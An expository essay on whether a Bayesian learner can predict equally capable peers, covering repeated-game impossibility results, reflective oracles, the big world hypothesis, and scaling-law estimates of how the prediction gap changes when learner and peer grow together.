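It is easy to find small sets of strategies that contain a best reply to any belief about which of them the other player uses. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can gain in a single round by defecting. When the game is repeated, one such set consists of the strategies that cooperate until some round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. Once either player has defected, the other is certain to defect from then on, so defecting is the best reply. Before that, a player only has to choose when to defect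 first, and each choice corresponds to a strategy in the set.

Leike and colleagues point out that the set can stop working if tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, is added to it. A player who thinks the other might use tit-for-tat may have reason to resume cooperating after a defection, and the best reply is then no longer in the set. They comment that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, but two players in the same game cannot each be more powerful than the other.

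### Two learners who take each other for coins

Suppose two learners play matching pennies, and each assumes that the other tosses a coin with some fixed but unknown bias. Each initially considers every bias equally likely, so after the other has shown heads h times in n rounds, it estimates the probability of heads as (h + 1)/(n + 2). Each then shows the side more likely to win, or heads if both are equally likely.

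| Round | Matcher's estimate of heads | Matcher shows | Mismatcher's estimate of heads | Mismatcher shows | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | heads | 0.50 | heads | matcher |
| 2 | 0.67 | heads | 0.67 | tails | mismatcher |
| 3 | 0.50 | heads | 0.75 | tails | mismatcher |
| 4 | 0.40 | tails | 0.80 | tails | matcher |
| 5 | 0.33 | tails | 0.67 | tails | matcher |
| 6 | 0.29 | tails | 0.57 | tails | matcher |
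| 7 | 0.25 | tails | 0.50 | heads | mismatcher |
| 8 | 0.33 | tails | 0.44 | heads | mismatcher |

The runs of identical moves get longer as the game goes on. Just before round 990, the matcher shows tails 87 times in a row. During that run, the mismatcher's estimate for heads falls only from 52% to 48%, because the new tails count for little beside the hundreds of earlier rounds. Over all 990 rounds, the matcher guesses its opponent's move correctly 49% of the time and the mismatcher 51%. Predicting that the matcher would repeat its last move would have been right about 98% of the time.

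Each player follows a fixed rule that depends on the other's past moves, rather than choosing at random like a coin. On average, the play still looks like the equilibrium, since both players show heads in almost half of the rounds. Neither player considered that the other might follow such a rule, so the true environment is outside both hypothesis classes. Size is not the reason, since the rule takes only a few lines to write down and both learners could easily run it.

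Adding the missing rule wouldn't solve the problem either. If each learner allowed that the other might be a coin-estimating learner, and became convinced of it, each would start to play a best reply to such a learner. Both would then have stopped being coin-estimating learners, so their beliefs about each other would be wrong again.

### When no belief works

This pattern occurs in many infinitely repeated games. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that in these games, players whose beliefs are diverse in a certain sense each choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises the result, showing that for a large class of games, no beliefs can satisfy three conditions together: the players can learn to predict the strategies they consider possible, those strategies include good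 replies to the beliefs, and the set of strategies is sufficiently diverse.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to be able to learn only the strategies that are optimal to play, not every strategy they consider possible. This weaker requirement can be met in many of the games Nachbar covers, including coordination games, in which the players gain by doing the same thing.

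The two coin-estimating learners illustrate why coordination is easier. Suppose they now have to choose the same side of a road to drive on. If both start on the left, each estimates a probability of 2/3 that the other will drive on the left, then 3/4, then 4/5, and so on. Each therefore keeps left forever, which confirms the other's estimate, and a coin that always shows "left" describes each of them perfectly. But if they start on opposite sides and each returns to its original side whenever its estimate is 50%, both will change sides every round and never choose the same one.

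A learner may also be unable to predict another player because it doesn't know what that player wants. Foster and Young (2001) prove in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* that, when players don't know each other's payoffs, there are games in which perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. For a positive fraction of the time, the predicted probability of some action differs substantially from the true one. This happens because a player acts on its prediction, and the opponent sees the action and may change its own behaviour, which makes the prediction wrong. The theorem applies to players who can learn about each other only from their actions.

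Wyeth and colleagues explain the result with matching pennies. A rational player chooses at random only if both sides are equally good for it. Suppose the matcher gets 1.01 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. The two sides are equally good only if it believes that the mismatcher shows heads with a probability of exactly 1/2.01, or about 0.4975. If the bonus for heads is instead a random real number that the mismatcher doesn't know, the chance that the matcher's belief equals the required value is zero. The matcher therefore never chooses at random. If the mismatcher learned to predict the matcher's choices, it would win every round, and a matcher that predicted this would change its move. So the two can't both predict each other well and both play rationally.

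### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that programs can query about other programs that also use it. A query consists of the text of a program T, an input and a number p. The oracle always answers yes if T outputs 1 on that input with probability above p, and always answers no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Leike and colleagues also let the oracle assign the missing probability when a program sometimes runs forever.

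Allowing the oracle to answer at random prevents contradictions. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above ½, then output 1 only if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be false. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, the case in which the oracle may answer at random.

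Legg's contrarian sequence defeats a predictor in the same way. With a reflective oracle, the sequence behaves like a fair coin. No predictor can guess the next term better than chance, but assigning probability ½ to each outcome is now a correct prediction.

The oracle gives a set of equally powerful learners a grain of truth in four steps:

1. Every agent and every hypothesis may use the same oracle. The hypothesis class contains every environment that a program with this oracle can compute.
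2. The learner gives each of these hypotheses a positive prior weight and averages their predictions. With the oracle's help, a program can compute this average, so the average is in the class too.
3. To choose between two actions with estimated values of 0.7 and 0.4, the learner writes a program that outputs 1 with a probability of (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.65. It asks the oracle whether this is above ½. The answer is yes, so it takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle may choose at random.
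4. The learner's best strategy is therefore itself something that a program with the oracle can compute. An environment that contains other learners of the same kind is in the hypothesis class.

Matching pennies was so difficult because it involved equal values. An ordinary program can estimate two values more and more closely, but if they are equal, it can never prove that from its estimates. The oracle settles such ties in a way that keeps everyone's beliefs consistent. So a learner can have equals in its environment and still have the truth among its hypotheses, as long as they all have access to the same oracle.

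### What the 2025 results add

In 2016, Leike and colleagues concentrated on players who don't know which game they are in. Kalai and Lehrer had studied Bayesian players who do know the game. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, report that it neither formulated nor proved the solution to this second case fully correctly, and they supply the proof. Their players start with beliefs that cover every strategy a program with the oracle can compute, play best replies, and come to play almost as in an equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the current round end up choosing each side about half the time.

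Wyeth and colleagues also explain why this doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems. They trace Nachbar's result to a condition that every random strategy in the set has a deterministic counterpart, which always makes moves that the random strategy gives reasonable probability. The set built with the oracle contains random strategies that have no such counterpart. Foster and Young's argument needs payoffs that can differ by any real number, but the new construction covers only games that programs can compute. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

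They also construct an agent that is uncertain even about its own future strategy and predicts its own next actions instead of planning them. The oracle lets this agent include its own strategy among those it considers possible.

Even a learner with a grain of truth, meaning that its hypotheses include the true environment, can make bad decisions. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two such Bayesian players play matching pennies without knowing the game. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one third. Either could win every round by changing its moves. But each gives very high prior probability to losing all future rewards if it departs from its habit, so neither ever tries.

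Leike and colleagues replace the best reply with Thompson sampling. The learner picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the learner try actions it would otherwise avoid. If all players learn this way, the probability that each plays within ε of its best reply tends to 1.

### How much this helps a bounded learner

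No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues show that one of them is limit computable, which means a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although nobody can tell when a guess has become reliable. Their program lists all possible questions and looks for a consistent set of answers to the first k of them, with each answer rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). It checks consistency by running each program for k steps, and backtracks when it can't continue consistently. For the first ten questions alone, there are about 10^30 possible sets of answers. The search need not examine them all, but the proof sets no limit on how long it takes to get close to the right answers.

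Demski and Garrabrant list the need for unlimited processing power among the main limitations of agents based on reflective oracles. A bounded learner lacks that power, and its limited running time was the best reason to think it can't have the true environment among its hypotheses. The oracle removes the contradictions of mutual prediction by adding computing power, but it doesn't fix the learner's shortage of time.

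The players must also share one oracle. When a question has no definite answer, two reflective oracles can settle it differently, and then one player's hypotheses may be wrong about the other. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify for people. They speculate that it may be reasonable for agents that partly cooperate, such as members of a common culture. They also note that people can't simulate each other's reasoning forever, and they regard the oracle as one possible model of how the simulation stops.

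The results refute the strongest version of the argument, that having equals in the environment by itself makes a true hypothesis logically impossible. The argument remains plausible for ordinary programs with limited time, but it isn't a theorem about every such learner. For example, two drivers who keep to the left each have a true and very simple model of the other. The argument is strongest when the peers' detailed reasoning affects what the learner sees, that reasoning allows no shortcuts, and the peers gain by being unpredictable.

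### What a best-in-class guarantee still gives

A learner without a true hypothesis can still predict nearly as well as the best hypothesis it has. The mismatcher modeled its opponent as a coin with a fixed bias, so its total surprise over 990 rounds can exceed that of the best such coin by at most ln(991), or about 6.9 nats.

But the best fixed coin has a total surprise of about 685 nats, hardly less than pure guessing. A hypothesis that gives a 98% chance to "the matcher repeats its last move" has a total of only about 102 nats. If the mismatcher had included this hypothesis with a prior weight of one tenth, its total on the same sequence would have been at most about 105 nats. Including a false hypothesis that predicts better can therefore greatly reduce a learner's surprise, and the learner doesn't have to know in advance which hypothesis that is.

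The learner benefits from this only if it can run its hypotheses. For beliefs whose consequences take a long time to work out, Demski and Garrabrant point to work on logical induction by Garrabrant and colleagues. A perfectly consistent Bayesian can't be led into any set of bets that is certain to lose money. Logical induction requires protection only against such bets that can be found by quick calculation, and a bounded learner has a better chance of meeting that standard.

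The guarantee is weaker for a learner that acts on its predictions. Suppose that after round 990 the mismatcher starts betting that the matcher will repeat its last move, while the matcher goes on estimating the bias of a coin as before. The mismatcher's new moves change the matcher's estimates, and the matcher switches sides every three rounds. The rule that had been right 98% of the time is now right only 67% of the time. The mismatcher still gains, since it used to win about half the rounds. But it could not have predicted the size of the gain from its record of past predictions, because a best-in-class guarantee compares hypotheses only on the sequence that occurred, and different moves would have produced a different sequence.

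## Whether the gap closes when learner and peers grow together

If a learner is too slow to run a true hypothesis about its peers, gaining more computing power may not bring it closer to predicting them, because its peers may gain it just as fast.

### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue that the world will stay too large for any agent to model, however much computing power becomes available. Javed presented this "big world hypothesis" in a talk summarised by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, gives the version that Javed and Sutton published in 2024. They argue that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. It can't perceive the world's full state or represent the best action for every state, so it has to decide well with a limited understanding. In Sequoia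 Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they add that such an agent has to keep updating its approximations. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that do this.

Jeen reports that Javed and Sutton give two reasons to expect that agents won't catch up with the world as computers improve, though they gradually would if the world stayed the same. Better computers come with finer sensors, which produce more data to explain, and more computing power also fills the world with more complex agents. In their example, a learner simulating a game of Go against a beginner can treat the beginner's moves as nearly random, but to simulate a game against AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, it has to model AlphaZero's complicated strategy.

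The argument about sensors is the weaker of the two, because a learner can often ignore the extra detail. A robot can catch a ball without knowing the texture of the ball's surface. But a learner can't ignore a strong opponent's strategy, since it affects whether the learner wins. The Go example shows only that a stronger peer takes more effort to model. Whether the gap closes depends on how fast that effort grows compared with the learner's own capacity, which the example doesn't show.

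### What extra capacity achieves

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) makes parts of the hypothesis precise. It defines a learner's capacity c as the most information its internal state can hold about its past observations. The learner's error is the average KL divergence from the probabilities justified by the full history to those justified by its internal state. This definition of error covers limited memory but not limited running time, because it assumes that the learner makes the best possible prediction from what it remembers.

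Suppose a learner has met 1,000 peers many times, and each peer either always answers yes or always answers no. In each round, a random peer appears and answers. With the full history, the learner could predict every answer. If it can remember the answers of only 100 peers, it has to guess in 90% of the rounds, and its average error is 0.9 × ln 2, or about 0.62 nats.

A learner with room for all 1,000 habits would make no errors, so this world is not big in Kumar and colleagues' sense. They call an environment k-complex if the lowest possible error for a learner of capacity c shrinks in proportion to 1/c^k, for some positive k. When k is 1, ten times the capacity always cuts the error to a tenth, and some error remains at any finite capacity. They took this idea from language models, whose error also falls as a power of their resources. In many classical statistical problems, by contrast,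 the error falls exponentially, and further capacity soon makes almost no difference.

They also want a world in which the best learner of limited capacity never stops learning. The example with 1,000 peers doesn't meet this condition either. All peers are equally likely to appear next, so a learner that memorises 100 habits and then ignores everything else does as well as any other learner of its size. If peers who appeared recently were more likely to return, the learner would have to keep replacing old habits with new ones. Kumar and colleagues prove that the long-run error is the sum of the error from forgetting, which is losing stored information that would have helped with later predictions, and the error from "implasticity", which is failing to store useful new information. Once its memory is full, the learner has to accept one or the other with each new habit.

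They illustrate such a world with Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. This simple rule can run any computer program. The learner sees only part of the row and must predict what it will see next. When Kumar and colleagues trained neural networks of different depths on this task, the error fell roughly as a power of the depth.

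So far, the environment has stayed fixed while the learner's capacity varied, but the peers can grow too. In the habits example, if the learner gets room for 100,000 habits and the number of peers rises to a million, the learner still has to guess in 90% of the rounds, and its error is still 0.62 nats. More generally, suppose the error depends on (m/c)^k, where m is the amount of relevant detail in the peers' behaviour and c is the learner's capacity. If c increases a hundredfold, the error falls if m grows less than a hundredfold, stays the same if m grows exactly as much, and rises if m grows more. The definition of a k-complex environment does not determine which of these will happen.

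### An agent inside its world

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, by Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, derives the limit on an agent's capacity from the agent's place inside its environment, rather than setting the limit by hand. One suitable environment is Conway's Game of Life, an unlimited grid of black and white cells in which each cell changes according to the colours of its eight neighbours. The Game of Life can run any program, so an agent can exist as a pattern in a finite part of the grid. The agent can be any finite size, but its memory is always finite and it is always smaller than the grid.

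The paper proposes a measure called interactivity for how well an agent keeps adapting. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and outputs, minus the length of the shortest program that does so given the agent's past. Three simple cases, which ignore a few bits of overhead, show how the measure works.

| The agent's next 1,000 bits | Shortest program | Shortest program given the past | Interactivity |
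|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0 bits | about 0 bits | about 0 |
| New coin flips | about 1,000 bits | about 1,000 bits | about 0 |
| A repeat of the last 1,000 coin flips | about 1,000 bits | about 0 bits | about 1,000 |

Interactivity is high only if the future is complicated but the past makes it predictable. In the last case, the agent needs about 1,000 bits of memory. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's maximum interactivity is between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, apart from a constant. An agent that seeks interactivity can therefore always use more capacity.

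No program can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so the practical version of the measure uses prediction errors. It compares a predictor that keeps learning with a frozen copy of itself. If the frozen copy's errors over the next few steps add up to 9 and the learning predictor's add up to 2, the interactivity is 7. An agent whose predictor stops learning scores zero, because the predictor and its frozen copy then make the same errors. The paper's theorem that such an agent is suboptimal therefore follows largely from how the score is defined.

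In the experiment, the agent's only input was its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers. One network chose the actions, and a linear predictor tried to forecast them. The network was rewarded for actions that the predictor could not yet forecast but could learn to. Networks with only linear layers sustained their interactivity by producing slowly changing waves. Making these networks wider helped a little, and making them deeper helped a lot. In networks with the more common ReLU neurons, interactivity soon fell close to zero, and the actions showed no predictable structure.

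Lewandowski and colleagues caution that they used at most four layers and that their training method can become unstable in deep networks, which may explain part of the difference. The experiment supports the idea that an agent can keep using extra capacity, but it included no peers, so it provides no evidence about whether a growing learner keeps up with others that grow at the same rate.

### The gap on a fixed body of text

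For language models, a scaling law gives one answer. Suppose a learner has N parameters, its peer has k times as many, and both train on the same amount of text. A simpler form of the law for ordinary training, with D training tokens, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The two models differ only in the middle term, so the gap between their losses on new text is

gap = A/N^a − A/(kN)^a = A · N^(−a) · (1 − k^(−a))

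Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a is 0.34 and A is about 406. The table uses these values for a peer that is always ten times as large as the learner.

| Learner | Peer | Learner's size term (nats per token) | Peer's size term | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 0.354 | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| 10 billion | 100 billion | 0.162 | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| 100 billion | 1 trillion | 0.074 | 0.034 | 0.040 |
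| 1 trillion | 10 trillion | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.018 |

When both models grow a thousandfold, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1,000^0.34, or about 10.5. With an exponent of 0.17, it would shrink by a factor of only 3.2. For any positive exponent, the gap approaches zero as both models grow. The larger sizes in the table are far beyond those of the models that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their fit.

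One can still argue from these numbers that the gap hasn't closed. The learner's size term is always 10^0.34, or about 2.2, times as large as its peer's, so by this measure the learner remains just as far behind. The total gap also depends on the length of the text. A gap of 0.192 nats per token adds up to 192 nats over 1,000 tokens, and a gap of 0.018 nats per token adds up to 180 nats over 10,000. If larger models also have to handle texts ten times as long, the total gap barely shrinks.

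### Text that the peers write

The calculation uses a fixed body of text, mostly written by people. A learner among peers also has to predict what its peers write, and the loss gap doesn't measure how well it does that. Suppose that in some context the next word is equally likely to be A or B. One model gives A a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.4. Both have a loss of 0.714 nats, so the gap between them is zero. But the KL divergence from one model to the other is 0.081 nats, because they err in opposite directions.

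Still, two models that both approach the truth must also approach each other. The share of probability on which two models disagree is at most the sum of their disagreements with the truth. Pinsker's inequality limits each model's disagreement with the truth to the square root of half the KL divergence between them. If training text is unlimited and E is exactly the loss of a perfect predictor, the size terms in the table are these divergences.

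| | 1 billion and 10 billion | 1 trillion and 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's disagreement with the truth | at most 0.42 | at most 0.13 |
| Peer's disagreement with the truth | at most 0.28 | at most 0.09 |
| Average overlap of learner and peer | at least 0.29 | at least 0.78 |

The overlap also determines how often a large model accepts a small one's guesses. For the gap to close, the overlap on human text would have to approach 1 as both models grow.

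This argument doesn't apply to text that a peer writes. After models learn to predict human text, developers train them further, often in different ways, so two peers may no longer have the same target probabilities. A peer may also mention a name from a document that the learner hasn't seen, and even a very large learner can't predict that name. A peer that reasons at length before answering may base its answer on calculations that the learner has no time to repeat. Each of these differences can persist, or even grow, while both models become better at predicting ordinary text.

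### Strength in games

The effect of joint growth is easier to see in a game because the opponent is part of what the learner faces. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero on Connect Four, where players try to line up four pieces, and Pentago, where they try to line up five on a board whose quarters they can rotate. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself and chooses its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Neumann and Gros varied the width of the network's layers from 4 to 256 neurons, trained each version six times, and had the resulting players compete.

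They described the results with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every player i a strength γ_i. Player i's expected score against player j, with a draw counting as half a win, is γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j). They found that strength in Connect Four grows in proportion to N^0.88, where N is the network's number of parameters. The expected score is therefore

E_i = 1/(1 + (N_j/N_i)^0.88)

The learner's expected score depends only on the ratio of the two networks' sizes. If its opponent has ten times as many parameters, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^0.88), or about 12%. It stays the same if both networks grow a thousandfold, because the ratio is still ten. The exponent for Pentago, 0.87, gives almost the same result.

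The disadvantage at a given ratio depends on the resource. Strength grew more slowly with training computation, with an exponent of 0.55 for networks of the best size, so a learner with a tenth of its opponent's training computation would have an expected score of 22%. For small versions of the board game Hex, Neumann and Gros estimate an exponent of about 1.3 from results that Jones published in 2021, which would put the expected score at the same ratio below 5%. In all these cases, if both players grow by the same factor, the score stays the same for as long as the power law holds.

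In Connect Four, the law stops holding when the networks approach perfect play. The largest ones came within 10 Elo points of a perfect player, which means an expected score of about 49% against it. Beyond that point, a larger network has almost nothing left to gain, so a smaller one can catch up. Joint growth therefore closes the gap in a game simple enough to master. In a more complex game, the players would have to grow much further before this happened.

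A larger network is not always stronger, either. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) discusses inverse scaling in AlphaZero, in which performance gets worse as the network grows, so the smaller player may have the advantage. It attributes inverse scaling partly to training targets that keep changing for some positions but not others.

The expected score also doesn't measure how well the learner predicts its opponent. A player can lose to moves it foresaw. Neumann and Gros found that a network's error on positions evaluated by a game solver was a poor predictor of its playing strength.

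When the task is prediction, a learner can do worse as it and its target grow together. In Ben-Porath's matching pennies game, the target repeats a list of n coin flips, and a predictor with n³ states loses its advantage as n grows. The predictor's number of states grows faster than the target's, but the number of bits it can store grows much more slowly than the list.

### Do larger models become more alike?

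Jeen contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. They observed that as developers train vision and language models with more parameters, data and computation, the models' internal representations become more similar. They suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, for three reasons:

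1. A model that has to do more tasks has fewer possible solutions, because each solution must work for all of them.
2. A larger model can represent more functions, so two large models are more likely to both find the best representation, if there is one.
3. Deep networks tend to find simple functions that fit the data, and this tendency may become stronger as they grow.

If this is right, a learner's own representations would become a better guide to its peers. Similarity seemed to help when models described the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B.

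But two models may represent a question almost identically and give different answers because their developers rewarded different things. Large models could also still be very different in 2024. In Binder and colleagues' experiments that year, GPT-4o predicted Llama 3.1 70B's answers poorly, even after training on examples of Llama's behaviour.

Goel and colleagues looked at behaviour more directly and reported in 2025 that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Similar mistakes matter because accurate models agree on most questions anyway. Suppose a learner and its peer take a test with four options per question, and the learner predicts that the peer will give the same answers it does. Suppose also that the two are equally accurate, that they make their mistakes independently, and that each wrong option is equally likely.

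| Accuracy of both models | Learner predicts the peer's answer | Learner predicts the peer's answer when the peer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 65% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.7% |

At one extreme, the learner predicts its peer's answers correctly more often as both models improve, but becomes worse at predicting the peer's mistakes. At the other, the models make all the same mistakes, so the learner predicts every answer, including the wrong ones. Goel and colleagues' result suggests that real models fall between these extremes and move towards the second as they improve.

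Shared mistakes are also a problem for the idea that models converge on reality, because a model that had fully converged would make no mistakes. Some of the similarity may instead come from developers using much the same web text, network designs and training methods. That would still make peers easier to predict, but only while developers keep working in similar ways. It would help less with predicting a peer with a new design, or a person.

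Jeen presents the two hypotheses as opposite ends of a scale and expects the world to remain too big to simulate in the short run but to become smaller in the long run. Both hypotheses can also be true at once. Peers might come to share one model of physics, language and common knowledge while keeping their own memories, goals and current calculations. A growing learner would then get better at predicting what its peers have in common, and more of its remaining errors would be about how they differ. Neither hypothesis covers an opponent that gains by being unpredictable. Two ideal rock-paper-scissors players could have identical representations and still predict each other's moves only a third of the time.

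### The missing measurement

None of these studies measures how well a learner predicts a peer as both grow at a fixed size ratio. A suitable experiment would take models that differ only in size and pair each with one ten times as large. The larger model in each pair would write texts, and the experimenters would compute the KL divergence from its probabilities to the smaller model's at every token, then plot the average divergence against the size of the pair. A falling line would mean that growth alone brings the learner closer to its peer.

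Existing results only partly test whether the gap closes when learner and peers grow together. In published results, Qwen2.5-0.5B reached an acceptance rate of 0.69 with a target 28 times its size, and Qwen2.5-3B reached 0.65 with one about 37 times its size. The larger pair did slightly worse, but its ratio was also higher, and two pairs can't establish a trend. Busbridge and colleagues' distillation experiments cover many more pairs, but their largest model was less than 90 times the size of their smallest, so at a fixed size ratio of ten, both models could grow only about ninefold. Their students also trained on the teachers' probabilities, which are usually unavailable to a learner.

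The experiment would need several versions, because the models could diverge for different reasons. One version would first train the smaller model on the larger one's texts, to show how much of the divergence a learner can remove through experience. Another would pair models from different developers, since models of one family probably resemble each other more than most peers do. A third would let the larger model reason privately before it writes. It would also help to ask the smaller model about both the larger model's words and its choices, because the two may change in opposite directions.

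The result should include the total divergence over a whole answer as well as the average per token. If a thousandfold increase in size cut the divergence per token to a tenth but made the peer's answers a hundred times as long, the total would rise tenfold.
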